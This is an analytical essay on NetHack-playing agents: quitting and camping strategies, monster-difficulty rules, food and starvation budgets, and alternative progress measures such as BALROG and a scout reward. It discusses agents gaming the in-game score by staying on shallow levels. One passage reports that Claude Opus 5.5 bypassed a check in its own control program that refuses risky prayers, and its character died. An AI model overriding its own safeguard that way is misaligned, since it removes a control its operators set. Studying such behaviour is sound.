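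Rog-O-Matic's code also distinguished between kinds of quitting, which the published figures for 2021 do not. If its rules produced no move and nobody was at the keyboard, the program ended the session with the message "gave up". If a person told it to stop, it recorded "user typing quit". Mauldin's comments list three other endings: being killed, winning, and "quit for scoreboard". After any of these three, the program used the result to adjust eight settings for later games, such as how readily it retreated or rested. The code has a Latin word for each of the three, and the one for quitting for the scoreboard appears to be "callidus" (cunning).

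## Keeping a weak character on the shallow levels

Stopping early only affected games that were already going well. To raise its median score, a team also had to get respectable scores from more of its Tourists, Healers and Wizards, which often die soon after they meet anything dangerous. NetHack's monsters get harder as the character goes deeper, so an agent could protect a weak character by keeping it near the surface.

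### How depth changes the monsters

NetHack gives every species of monster a difficulty, a number from 1 to 57. According to NetHackWiki's *Monster difficulty*, the number starts from the monster's level and usually rises with speed, good armour, ranged attacks or poison. When the game creates a random monster, it considers only species whose difficulty d satisfies

⌊D/6⌋ ≤ d ≤ ⌊(D + X)/2⌋

where D is the dungeon level, X is the character's experience level, and the brackets mean rounding down. This is the rule in NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.6.1/src/makemon.c*, and the NetHack Wiki describes the same rule for version 3.6.7, so it almost certainly held in the competition's 3.6.6 as well.

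A beginner has experience level 1. On dungeon level 1, the upper limit is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which allows jackals and sewer rats. On dungeon level 10, the limit is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, rounded down to 5.

| Dungeon level | Lowest difficulty | Highest, at experience level 1 | Highest, at experience level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 14 |

A beginner on dungeon level 10 faces the same upper limit on monster difficulty as a character of experience level 9 on dungeon level 1. The more experienced character is far better off because it has gained hit points and accuracy with each experience level. On the first floor, the limit rises by only one for every two experience levels, so a character that stays there gradually outgrows the monsters. If it goes down one floor for every experience level it gains, the limit rises as fast as its experience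 level.

Depth also makes individual monsters stronger. The game adjusts each new monster's level for the dungeon level and the character's experience level. When the character is at experience level 5, a monster whose species has a base level of 2 starts at level 1 on dungeon level 1 and at level 3 on dungeon level 10.

The difficulty limits do not cover monsters that NetHack's designers placed on particular floors. The most important case for a beginner is the Gnomish Mines, a side branch full of gnomes and dwarves. Its entrance is always on dungeon level 2, 3 or 4 (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, *Playing NetHack with LLMs*, 2024). A dwarf has difficulty 4, so the random rule would not create one for a beginner on any floor shallower than dungeon level 7. But a beginner who takes the wrong staircase can meet several dwarves on level 3. An agent that stays on the first floor cannot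 reach that staircase.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of how agents improve through experience, describes a game that shows the danger of descending too soon. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 while its character was still at experience level 1. With 3 of 18 hit points left, it bypassed a check in its own control program that refuses risky prayers, prayed, and the character died. It scored 576, with 500 of those points coming from depth. At a later stage of the study, the agent waited until the check allowed a prayer, survived and scored 25,822. By then its character had a maximum of 94 hit points. The risky prayer contributed to the first death, so we can't tell how much was due to depth, but a character with 18 hit points has little room for error on level 11.

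### AutoAscend's plan

According to Jeurissen and colleagues, AutoAscend's plan is to keep the character on the first dungeon level until it reaches experience level 8, and then to descend rapidly.

During the first stage, the program explores the floor, fights whatever appears and manages the character's health and hunger. At experience level 8, the hardest random monster on dungeon level 1 has difficulty 4. That limit rises quickly in the second stage, reaching 9 by dungeon level 10.

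Several side plans support the two stages. One is a solver for Sokoban, the branch of boulder puzzles. Before each push that could cut off the character's path, it checks for monsters, since one in the wrong place could ruin the solution. The program also drops items on altars to find out which are cursed, and sacrifices fresh corpses there for a chance at a powerful weapon from the character's god. A corpse's value as a sacrifice depends on the monster's difficulty, so the weak monsters on the first floor make poor sacrifices.

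The guide to the published code, *AutoAscend*, says the main plan is in a single function, alongside the routines for altars and for obtaining the sword Excalibur. Each strategy has a condition for starting it and a behaviour to carry out. The programmers could combine strategies with instructions such as "repeat", "until" and "preempt", which suit a plan like "fight and explore until experience level 8, then descend". *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) counts eleven high-level strategies in the code. A central controller checks their conditions at every step and decides which one acts next.

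The first stage takes a long time. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded 109,907 games by AutoAscend, with a median length of 19,991 turns. At one random monster every 70 turns, about 286 monsters appear in a game of that length. A character needs 1,280 experience points to reach experience level 8, or about 4.5 from each monster if it kills them all. A level 2 monster gives 5 points. This is a rough estimate, since some monsters arrive in groups and others are there from the start, but it suggests that the first floor supplies barely enough experience to complete the first stage in a typical game.

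The scores support this. In the same games, AutoAscend's median was 5,147 points, slightly more than a character earns from the kills needed to reach experience level 8. Gold also adds to the score, so a character with the median score had probably not quite reached that level. If the program followed its plan strictly, roughly half of its games ended before the character began its descent.

### Which agents stayed on the first level

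Hambro and colleagues plotted the share of games in which each finalist reached each dungeon level, broken down by role. They interpreted the plots as showing that two neural finalists, the first-placed RAPH and the third-placed entry, kept to the first level. Both went deeper in some games, and the organisers explain that characters can still fall through holes or teleport to other floors by accident.

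The monsters that killed the characters fit this interpretation. Jackals and sewer rats, which a beginner can meet on the first floor, were among the most common killers of both agents. The fourth-placed neural agent lost 10 percent of its games to dwarves, 8 percent to gnome lords and 5 percent to gnomes, so it had most likely been walking into the Gnomish Mines.

However, an agent can appear confined to the first dungeon level on such a plot either because it has no way of deciding to go down or because it is waiting for a condition that its characters seldom meet. RAPH's median score was about 1,800 points. If all of those points came from kills, they correspond to about 450 experience points, or experience level 6. If RAPH had used AutoAscend's rule, most of its characters would still never have left the first dungeon level.

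RAPH apparently quit games at a certain score, which makes this harder to judge. If that score was near its median, the agent would have quit thousands of points before reaching experience level 8, and a plan to descend at that level would never have taken effect. The organisers nevertheless describe the restriction as intentional, and RAPH's team, which wrote part of the same report, presumably agreed.

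Whether an agent is waiting to descend or staying on the shallow levels for good matters most in its strongest games. A few of AutoAscend's Valkyries reached dungeon level 10, so the agent did use some of the strength it had built up. An agent that never descends gains nothing from its character's strength except more kills on the same floor. To tell waiting from staying, a researcher would need to know each character's experience level when it first took the stairs, and how many strong characters never took them. The organisers' plots show only whether a game reached a floor, so they don't distinguish a fall through a trapdoor from a planned descent.

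### Who chose to stay

AutoAscend's programmers wrote the rule for when to leave the first floor, and the program did not learn it. The other leading symbolic agents also followed hand-written strategies. According to Hambro and colleagues, these often included explicit goals such as finding Minetown, a settlement several floors down in the Gnomish Mines, so at least some of these teams meant their characters to descend.

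Although RAPH was a neural entry, its programmers, too, must have decided whether the character would descend. Its trained network could choose among nineteen actions, and none of them was the key for going downstairs. When no monster was near, hand-written code went through a list of skills and used the first one that applied. If the list had no skill for descending, or if another skill always came first, the character would stay on its current level. The network never encountered the decision in training, because the team trained it only on stretches of play with a hostile monster in view, joined together into artificial episodes.

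The third-placed neural agent is the only one of the three that may have learned to stay on the first floor. Piterbarg and colleagues identify it as Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which was not a language model despite its name. Its team trained it from scratch by reinforcement learning. It is the highest-placed entry that relied on training throughout, without RAPH's hand-written skills or Kakao Brain's special rewards for particular roles.

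Even here, learning is only one possible explanation. The team may have left the stairs out of the agent's available actions, or added rewards that favoured staying. The network may also have failed to learn to find and use the stairs. In that case, the agent stayed on the first floor because it played badly, and would have done so under almost any scoring rule.

Training on the score also might not teach an agent to stay on the shallow levels, because each new floor immediately brings 50 points. AutoAscend earned about a quarter of a point per turn in the games that Piterbarg and colleagues recorded. At that rate, a new floor is worth about 200 turns of play. Going down therefore lowers the total only if it shortens the character's expected life by more than about 200 turns, or by still more if the deeper monsters bring in points faster. That is quite likely for a Tourist, but a network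 has to learn it from deaths that may come long after the character took the stairs. Most training methods also discount later points, which raises the relative value of the immediate 50.

Kakao Brain's team, which came second among the neural entries, steered its trained network with extra rewards rather than written rules. It rewarded Healers for gaining hit points, Rangers for killing with fired missiles, Rogues and Tourists for killing with thrown weapons, and Wizards for killing with spells. None of these rewards was for depth. The organisers did not single this agent out as confined to the first floor, so rewards for fighting do not seem to have been enough to keep it there.

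Later accounts sometimes blur whether the agents or the entrants who built them chose to stay on early levels. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, says that many high-scoring agents in the challenge "learned to 'camp'" there. The organisers wrote in their results post that many entrants "elected" to do so. Their wording is closer to the evidence, because the three highest-scoring agents were all symbolic and RAPH, in fourth place, could not have learned to avoid the stairs.

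### Whether trained agents camp unaided

Since 2021, researchers have trained much larger networks on the in-game score, which might have settled whether agents learn to camp without a programmer's help. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained several agents for 30 billion steps each, three times as many as Kakao Brain used for each of its networks. In their best method, a learned controller switches between specialised behaviours, one rewarded for score and one for health. This method scored higher than agents without the division, and its score was still rising after about two weeks of training.

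Their main results show how the score grew, but not how deep the characters went or how long they stayed on each floor, so a high score could come from either patiently killing monsters near the surface or descending successfully. The main experiment also used a Monk, one of the strongest roles, which benefits least from camping. An agent can also become too cautious to score well. When the researchers gave an undivided agent an additional reward for health, it did no better, which they attribute to the reward discouraging both fighting and exploring.

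*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) calls the score "easily gameable by staying on the first dungeon level" and killing weak monsters as they appear, so it trains its agents on a reward for exploring the map. It cites six earlier works in support, including those by Küttler and colleagues and by Hambro and colleagues. The argument that the score can be gamed this way is sound, but the paper does not measure how often trained agents do it. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Hambro and colleagues, and it covers only one agent, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, whose behaviour has several possible causes.

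An experiment could settle the matter fairly easily. Researchers would train agents on the score alone, with no hand-written rules, let them use the stairs, and record how many turns each character spends on each floor. They would then train a second group the same way, but without points for kills on the first floor. If Tourists in the first group stayed near the surface and those in the second went down, the researchers could conclude that the first group had learned to stay for those points. If both groups stayed, the agents probably did not know how to leave.

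### Preparation or a dead end

The organisers had credited camping with helping Tourists and Healers, but they were harsher in their final report. They wrote that many teams had "indulged in" strategies that raised the score but hindered progress towards ascension.

The criticism is plainly right for an agent that never descends, since the Amulet is at the bottom of the dungeon. It is less convincing against AutoAscend, because human players also build up their characters before entering dangerous places. Jeurissen and colleagues mention that a player who finds the Gnomish Mines may put off exploring them until the character is stronger. Winning requires much of this preparation, because the compulsory quest is open only to characters of experience level 14 or above. Becoming stronger before descending is ordinary NetHack strategy, and AutoAscend's programmers could have defended a rule to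 do so without mentioning the score.

A player with a Valkyrie would not normally wait on the first floor until experience level 8, because the character gains experience faster a few floors down. At experience level 5, for instance, the random monsters on dungeon level 1 have a difficulty of at most 3, while those on dungeon level 5 go up to 5. Killing a level-5 monster gives more than twice as much experience as killing a level-3 one. Jeurissen and colleagues describe a single threshold, with no exception for strong roles. It made sense for a Tourist. A Valkyrie would finish above the median anyway, so a higher score for it would not raise the median, and the programmers had little reason to look for a better threshold.

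## Why agents that stay shallow starve

AutoAscend kept each character on the first floor until experience level 8, which could take most of a typical game of about 20,000 turns. During that time, the character had to find its food there. Hambro and colleagues wrote that restricting characters to the top of the dungeon "likely contributes" to the many deaths from hunger, because agents easily run out of food if they don't explore. They did not test this explanation, but NetHack's rules and the competition's records allow a partial check.

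### How hunger works

A character starts the game with 900 points of nutrition and loses one point per turn, according to NetHackWiki's *Nutrition*. Each attack uses another point. Casting a spell usually uses ten points per spell level, and most rings and amulets use one point every 20 turns.

The game's code sets the thresholds for each stage of hunger (NetHackWiki, *Source:NetHack 3.6.1/src/eat.c*). The last column of this table assumes that the character doesn't eat, pray or fight.

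| Nutrition | Status | When the character gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 150 | Hungry | turn 750 |
| 1 to 50 | Weak | turn 850 |
| 0 or less | Fainting | turn 900 |
| below −(100 + 10 × constitution) | dead of starvation | around turn 2,050, with a constitution of 14 |

A character with a constitution attribute of 14 starves when its nutrition falls below −240, and one with a constitution of 18 starves below −280.

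A character faints for ten turns as soon as its nutrition reaches zero. After that, it may faint again on any turn when it is awake. If its nutrition is 10k points below zero, the chance per turn is

(k + 1)/(k + 20)

and each faint lasts k + 10 turns. At −100, for example, the character has a 37 percent chance of fainting each turn, and stays unconscious for 20 turns when it does.

An unconscious character uses about a tenth as much nutrition as one that is awake, so starving takes a long time. By these rules, a character with a constitution of 14 lasts roughly 1,150 turns between its first faint and its death, and is unconscious for nearly 90% of them. About 16 new monsters appear on its floor in that time. Most characters that run out of food will therefore die of something else before they starve.

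Prayer can prevent this. Every character has a hidden counter that starts at 300 and falls by one each turn, and praying raises it again. According to NetHackWiki's *Prayer*, a character with a major problem can pray safely once the counter is at 200 or lower, and one with a minor problem can do so at 100 or lower. In the competition's version of the code, hosted by DragonFly BSD, being Hungry is a minor problem and being Weak or Fainting is a major one. A successful prayer for hunger sets nutrition back to 900.

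A character that has not prayed before can therefore pray safely when it first becomes Weak, as long as its luck is not negative and it has not angered its god. If it prays too soon, further prayers are unsafe while its god stays angry. Characters also pray for healing when they are close to death in a fight, which can use up the chance to pray for food.

### A food budget for the first floor

NetHack creates a new monster about once every 70 turns. In that time, the character uses 70 points of nutrition, plus one for each attack. If it needs five attacks to kill a monster, it uses 75 points for every monster that appears.

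Let q be the share of monsters that leave a corpse the character can eat, v the average nutrition of those corpses, and a the number of attacks per monster. The character can live on corpses alone if

q × v ≥ 70 + a

Whether it can do so depends on which monsters turn up. The chance that a dead monster leaves a corpse varies, as Steelypips (2005), a guide to food in an older version of NetHack, explains. Three common monsters of the first floor show how much the supply of food can differ:

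| Monster | Chance of a corpse | Nutrition | Average food per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal | 1 in 2 | 250 | 125 |
| Newt | 1 in 3 | 20 | 7 |
| Sewer rat | 1 in 4 | 12 | 3 |

A character that met only jackals would have more food than it needed, while one that met only newts and rats would starve almost as quickly as if it ate nothing. Jackals often come in packs, but a character that eats too much chokes, so it has to leave some of the corpses, which soon rot. The character's pet may also eat a corpse first.

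Suppose that three monsters in ten leave an edible corpse, worth 100 points on average. Each monster then provides 30 points, against the 75 that the character uses. Over a game of 20,000 turns, the budget looks like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Needed for 20,000 turns | 20,000 |
| Needed for five attacks on each of 286 monsters | 1,430 |
| Starting nutrition | 900 |
| Food from corpses | 8,580 |
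| Shortfall | 11,950 |

The character could cover the shortfall with about 15 food rations, at 800 nutrition points each, or about 13 successful prayers. The shortfall depends heavily on how much nutrition corpses are assumed to provide. If the average monster provided 75 points instead of 30, there would be no shortfall.

Prayer alone could in principle cover the deficit. With this supply of corpses, 900 points last about 1,400 turns, much longer than the 500 turns AutoAscend waited between prayers. But each prayer has to succeed, and the character has to survive until it prays. If it prays only after fainting, and has a 3 percent chance of being killed each time it faints, it has about a one-in-three chance of dying that way over 13 faints.

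Some roles start with food that doesn't spoil, which NetHackWiki lists as a major factor in how hard a role is to play. Healers start with a spell that turns boulders into meat, though an agent could easily overlook this use. Each boulder provides 2,000 points of nutrition, so a Healer with a few nearby could stay on the first floor for thousands of turns without hunting.

Other characters need to explore. Each floor has a limited amount of food, and most of it does not come back once taken. *Exploration in NetHack With Secret Discovery* concludes from this that players have to move to new floors fairly quickly. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) likewise describes the search for safe food as a continual task. Characters also have to leave the first floor to reach Minetown, which often has a food shop, and Sokoban, where most of the random items are food. These are two of the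 best places to stock up.

Staying near the surface does not lead to starvation in every dungeon game. Angband, a similar game, normally creates a new floor with fresh monsters and items each time the character takes the stairs. Its automatic player, the Borg, can therefore keep collecting supplies on shallow floors or buy food in the town on the surface. NetHack keeps each floor as the character left it, so going back to level 1 does not replace food the character has already eaten.

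### How many characters starved

Hambro and colleagues counted the games in which the character starved to death. Each finalist's count combines three submissions, for a maximum of 12,288 games. The last column leaves out games that ended in "quit", because a character can't starve after the agent has quit.

| Agent | Starved | Share of 12,288 games | Share without "quit" games |
|---|---|---|---|
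| AutoAscend (symbolic, 1st) | 567 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Symbolic, 2nd | 572 | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Symbolic, 3rd | 808 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Symbolic, 4th | 467 | 3.8% | about 4% |
| RAPH (neural, 1st) | 416 | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| Neural, 2nd | 289 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Neural, 3rd | 721 | 5.9% | about 6% |
| Neural, 4th | 42 | 0.3% | about 0.3% |

The true shares may be slightly higher, since some agents may not have completed all their games.

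These figures leave out most of the harm from hunger. NetHack records both what killed a character and what made it helpless when it died, as in "killed by a jackal, while fainted from lack of food". Characters had fainted from hunger when they died in 32 percent of AutoAscend's games, 18 percent of the second symbolic agent's and 29 percent of the third's. Fainting from hunger also came first on the organisers' list of conditions that left characters helpless at death for each of the top three neural agents.

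The two sets of figures may overlap. The code sets the reason for helplessness to "fainted from lack of food" whenever a character faints, so a character that starved while unconscious could appear in both. Even if every starved character was counted in both, something else killed a fainted character in at least 27 percent of AutoAscend's games, 13 percent of the second symbolic agent's and 22 percent of the third's. Other causes killed several times as many fainted characters as starvation did, which fits the long period of helplessness that the rules produce.

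### Did staying shallow cause the starvation?

The organisers' plots suggest that RAPH and the third neural agent, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, kept to the first floor. Excluding games that ended in "quit", about 6 percent of each of these two agents' characters starved, compared with 2.6 percent for Kakao Brain's agent, which came second among the neural entries, and about 0.3 percent for the fourth. The two agents that seem to have stayed on the first floor starved more often, as the organisers' explanation predicts.

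However, the fourth agent may have starved so rarely because its characters died of other things first, often in fights with dwarves and gnomes. Starvation also became a less prominent cause of death as Küttler and colleagues trained their own agents in 2020. Those agents were most likely learning to descend and fight, and dying in combat before they could starve. A low number of starvation deaths can therefore mean either that an agent found plenty of food or that its characters died young.

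A better measure would be how often characters ran short of food, regardless of what killed them. By that measure, the neural agents differ much less. Characters became Weak in 94 percent of games for both RAPH and Kakao Brain, even though Kakao Brain's agent was not confined to the first floor, and in 87 percent for Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5. Kakao Brain's characters reached Fainting more often than RAPH's, in 43 percent of games against 31 percent, although RAPH's early quitting probably lowered its figure.

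How the agents ate and prayed also affects these numbers. AutoAscend's programmers had told it to pray for food only once the character was Fainting. Since a character faints as soon as it enters that state, this rule made at least one faint almost inevitable before each prayer for food. AutoAscend reached Fainting in about 95 percent of its games, but because of this rule, that rate alone doesn't prove a desperate shortage of food. The second symbolic agent's characters became Weak in 97 percent of games, slightly more often than AutoAscend's, but reached Fainting in only 29 percent. The second agent may have prayed while they were Weak, although it could also have found food in time.

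AutoAscend gained little by waiting to pray. A character that prays when it first becomes Weak gives up at most 50 points of nutrition, or about 50 turns, and avoids ten turns of helplessness. Praying earlier might therefore have prevented some of the deaths among fainted characters.

AutoAscend's figure for Weak is a better measure of food shortage than its figure for Fainting, which its rule for prayer may have raised. Its character became Weak in 95 percent of games. Its rules called for eating rations from the pack as soon as the character was Hungry, so a character that became Weak had usually run out of rations and found no safe corpse in time. AutoAscend therefore ran short of food in nearly every game.

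Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, by contrast, seems to have managed food badly even when it had some. Besides the 721 characters that starved, it lost 672 to food poisoning and 127 to choking, which usually comes from overeating. Angry gods killed another 506. RAPH, which used hand-written code for eating, lost only 14 characters to food poisoning and none to choking. Because RAPH mostly avoided these mistakes, staying on shallow levels more convincingly explains its starvation than Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5's.

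However, RAPH's characters killed a pet in 1,441 games, compared with 530 for AutoAscend. Killing a pet lowers a character's luck, and a character with negative luck cannot pray safely. Some of RAPH's characters may therefore have lost prayer, their last protection against starvation, because they accidentally killed a pet, which had nothing to do with staying on shallow levels.

The software can also make it hard for agents that rely on a trained network to eat. Eating something from the pack takes two keystrokes, the eat command and the letter of the item. According to Henaff and colleagues, the actions available in the NLE's standard score task often don't include the letter the agent needs. The agent can then give the eat command but can't choose its food, so it could starve with rations in its pack. They solved this by having the software pick a random item from the available choices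 after each eat command. In the competition, the organisers' neural baseline also used a restricted set of actions, and most neural entries built on one of the two baselines.

The third symbolic agent does not fit the explanation neatly either. It had the most starvation deaths of the eight finalists, but the organisers did not name it among the agents confined to the first floor. Its characters may have starved more often because they lived longer, since a character that lives for 20,000 turns has to deal with hunger many times and one that dies on turn 500 never does.

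### NetPlay with and without advice to stay near the surface

The closest thing to an experiment on this question is a 2024 test by Jeurissen and colleagues of an agent called NetPlay. It used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo to choose among ready-made skills such as exploring a floor, picking up an item or praying. The agent played a Valkyrie in every game. In 20 games, the researchers just told it to win. In another ten, they gave it a guide to better play that included a slightly relaxed version of AutoAscend's approach. The agent was to stay on the first two dungeon levels until it reached experience level 8.

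| Average per game | Without the guide (20 games) | With the guide (10 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 285 | 405 |
| Dungeon level reached | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Experience level | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Length in turns | 1,292 | 2,627 |

With the guide, characters stayed slightly shallower, gained more experience and survived about twice as long, but they often starved. The researchers blame the agent's tendency to stay on the first levels, where it did not find enough corpses to eat, and note that AutoAscend had a similar problem. Without the guide, games ended mainly because the agent got stuck and hit a time limit. Deaths from rotten food and from fighting came next, and the researchers did not list starvation as a cause.

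This comparison is suggestive but can't isolate the effect of staying shallow, because the guide also included advice to eat only freshly killed corpses, use altars to acquire items, and avoid getting stuck behind peaceful monsters. The advice about corpses was meant to prevent food poisoning, but an agent that took it literally might also have refused safe food from its pack. Other parts of the guide may have led to more starvation by helping characters survive longer.

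A character that never eats or prays takes about 2,000 turns to starve, or somewhat longer with a high constitution. The average game without the guide ended well before that, while the average game with the guide lasted long enough for starvation to become possible. Some increase in starvation would therefore be likely even if staying on the first two floors had no effect on the food supply.

With only ten guided games, chance could also account for part of the difference. The researchers label the spread of their results as standard errors, but the figures look more like standard deviations. AutoAscend's average score in their 100 test games was 11,342, with a spread of 11,625. If that were a standard error, the standard deviation of individual scores would be about 116,000, ten times the average. If the figures are standard deviations, the gap in survival time is about 2.5 standard errors,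 which is fairly strong evidence that the guide as a whole helped characters live longer, but little evidence about which piece of advice was responsible. The researchers also didn't count starvation deaths in their report, so readers can't compare starvation rates between the two groups.

NetPlay and AutoAscend had similar instructions about when to descend, so it is useful to compare their results. In the researchers' own tests with Valkyries, AutoAscend's characters lived for an average of 21,170 turns, about eight times as long as NetPlay's did with the guide. NetPlay's ten guided games totaled about 26,000 turns, so if only two of them ended in starvation, it starved once every 13,000 turns. If AutoAscend's competition games lasted about 20,000 turns on average, it starved roughly once every 430,000 turns and died of any cause after fainting once every 62,000. AutoAscend also had to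 feed weaker roles than Valkyries. Staying shallow limited both agents' food supply, but AutoAscend was far better at surviving on it.

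## What happens when the score is replaced by another measure

An agent that stayed on the first floor could keep earning points for as long as its character found something to eat. Researchers have since proposed measures that reward progress through the dungeon instead. Most of these give an agent little for killing jackals for 20,000 turns, but can give it a lot for rushing downstairs with a character that is about to die. Agents trained with a reward for reaching one particular place even went back to the first floor.

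### Checkpointed achievements

The organisers of the 2021 competition suggested ranking agents by checkpointed achievements, which are milestones on the way to winning. An agent gets credit for each milestone the first time it reaches it. The milestones might include solving Sokoban's boulder puzzles, completing the quest, taking the Amulet and ascending.

An agent cannot repeat a milestone, so staying on the first floor stops helping once the character has completed every milestone available there. Some milestones, such as the quest, also require a strong character, so an agent that rushes downstairs with a weak one cannot complete them.

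Such a list of milestones works less well for weak agents. Only about one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries reached dungeon level 10 in 2021. If the easiest milestone had been that deep, every entry would have had a median of zero milestones. To tell the entries apart, the organisers would have needed easier milestones, such as reaching dungeon level 5. An agent can pass those by taking the stairs as fast as it can, even if it dies on arrival.

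Milestones are also hard to learn from. Some of the NLE's tasks reward only a single checkpoint. In one, for instance, the agent receives a reward of 50 when it enters dungeon level 3 and nothing before that. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on these tasks in *Motif*. With only the task's own reward, the agents never reached level 3 or level 4 in the tasks that rewarded reaching them. An agent that has never passed a checkpoint cannot learn that passing it brings a reward. The in-game score also gives 50 points for a new floor, but it gives smaller amounts for kills and gold along the way, which an agent can learn from before it reaches the next floor.

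### BALROG's comparison with human players

BALROG is a benchmark that tests language models on games. Its designers rejected the in-game score because people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. As BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* explains, they used a dataset of games played by people and noted the dungeon level and experience level reached in each game, and whether the player won. From these they estimated a player's chance of winning after reaching a given level. An agent's progress is the higher of two such chances:

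progress = max(p(D), q(X))

where p(D) is the share of players who won after reaching dungeon level D, and q(X) the share who won after reaching experience level X. The starting levels count as 0 percent and an ascension as 100 percent.

Suppose the dataset held 1,000 games, of which 15 were wins. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Level reached | Players who reached it | Winners among them | Progress |
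|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon level 3 | 750 | 15 | 2% |
| Dungeon level 10 | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| Experience level 3 | 600 | 15 | 2.5% |
| Experience level 10 | 150 | 15 | 10% |

All 15 winners appear in every row because nobody can win without passing these levels, so the percentages depend only on how many losing players got that far.

A character that reaches dungeon level 10 at experience level 3 gets 6 percent, while one that reaches experience level 10 without going below dungeon level 3 gets 10 percent. A character that reaches level 10 in both also gets 10 percent, although it is in a better position than either of the others.

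The published results allow a rough estimate of the score for the best single game in BALROG's original tests, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. The model averaged 0.48 percent over five games, with a standard error of the same size. That happens when four of the five games score zero, so the best game must have scored about 2.4 percent.

The measure rewards reckless descent. It takes the higher of the two chances, so a low experience level never counts against a character who has gone deep, and dying carries no penalty. Claude Opus 5.5's beginner character, which dug down to dungeon level 11 and died there with 576 points, would get the same credit for depth as an expert's character on that floor. Some of the people in the dataset also dived recklessly, and their losses lower the percentages. But the average player's character at dungeon level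 11 is much stronger than one at experience level 1, and the measure gives the agent the average player's chances.

Side branches add to the problem. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which uses BALROG's measure as its main gauge of progress in NetHack, notes that progress isn't strictly linear because a character may backtrack or enter a branch such as the Gnomish Mines. The Mines have deep floors but are a dead end.

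Camping also still earns credit, since a character that stays on the first floor until experience level 8 gets the full credit for that level. But the experience needed for the next level doubles each time up to level 10, so a character that meets only weak monsters soon gains little more credit this way.

A simple fix would be to take the lower of the two chances instead of the higher. In the invented example, the diver would then get 2.5 percent, the camper 2 percent and the character that is strong on both scales 6 percent. BALROG could also estimate the chance of winning from both levels together, though there might be few human games in which a beginner reaches level 11.

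The way researchers combine results from several games can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a careful agent makes 3 percent progress in every game, while a reckless one makes 20 percent in one game out of ten and nothing in the rest. The careful agent has the higher average, 3 percent against 2. If each plays five games and only the best one counts, the reckless agent can expect about 8 percent, while the careful one still gets 3. The median, which the competition used, would have given the reckless agent zero.

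### The scout reward

ICLR Blogposts calls BALROG's measure principled and useful for evaluation, but too sparse to train on. The post proposes a reward called scout, which rises each time the player sees a new tile. An agent therefore earns reward at almost every step in unexplored territory, but none for staying on a floor it has already explored.

According to the post, an agent trained on scout reached significantly deeper levels and did not stay in the early part of the game, but the post gives no figures for depth. The experiment it reports instead tested whether agents explore more when the software lets them read menus and choose items more easily, and found a modest increase.

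The missing figures would be useful, because agents trained on the in-game score don't always stay on safe levels either. The agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the score descended greedily, collecting points for new floors and gold with little regard for the danger. *Efficient Models Deep Reinforcement Learning for NetHack Strategies* (Onuki, Tahara and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NLE's 2020 baseline, which trained on the score with a Monk, reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. So reinforcement learning on the score has produced agents that dive at least as clearly as it has produced agents that stay on safe levels. The diving is probably explained by the immediate 50 points for a new floor.

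Onuki and colleagues tested a mixed reward that added 20 points to the score for a new dungeon level, 15 for a new experience level, one for every 32 newly explored squares and small amounts for sensible eating. After 100 million steps of training, the average dungeon level was 1.28, against 1.18 for an agent trained on the score alone. They consider the extra rewards effective, but the gain is tiny, and an earlier score-only agent had averaged 1.24 after a quarter of the training, so luck may account for much of it. Their reward also has a loophole, because a hungry character earns points for choosing the eat command even if it eats nothing.

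#### Would a perfect explorer win?

ICLR Blogposts also makes a theoretical argument for scout. The dungeon has a finite number of tiles, so an agent cannot collect them forever. If winning adds a flat bonus, the post argues, an agent that maximises its reward will ascend.

Without time limits, discounting or danger, the argument is correct. The map of each floor has 21 × 79 = 1,659 positions, so 50 floors hold at most about 83,000 tiles. Once the agent has seen everything it can, only the bonus is left to earn. Under the in-game score, the agent can keep earning points because there are always more monsters to kill.

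Discounting makes the argument much less useful in practice, though it does not refute it. Onuki and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, and Henaff and colleagues put the length of a successful game at 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Even with a higher factor of 0.999, a bonus 10,000 steps away shrinks to 0.0045 percent of its value, so a bonus of a million tiles would count as 45. A perfect planner would still pursue the bonus after running out of tiles, because a tiny reward is better than none, but a trained network has to estimate that reward from experience. With a factor of 0.99, the discounted value of a bonus of 1 more than about 10,300 steps away is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number to represent.

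The route to victory makes this worse. On the way down, every floor is new and gives a large reward. After taking the Amulet, the character has to climb back through dozens of floors that it may already have explored, and scout gives no reward for exploring those again. The only new tiles are at the end of the climb, on the four Elemental Planes and the Astral Plane, which together have at most about 8,300. If the climb takes 10,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.999, all of those tiles together are worth less than half a tile at the start of the climb.

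The risk of death is a more direct objection. Suppose an agent is certain to win if it goes for the win now, but it could first explore a dangerous side branch with 1,000 unseen tiles. Let d be the chance that it dies there, and assume for simplicity that it sees all the tiles first either way. Ignoring discounting, exploring raises its expected reward if

1,000 > d × bonus

With a bonus of 1,000, the agent should explore the branch even if it is almost certain to die there, but with a bonus of 100,000 it should accept at most a 1 percent risk of death. So the post's "simple flat bonus" has to be large compared with the tiles an agent might still collect, or the best plan may well end in death instead of ascension.

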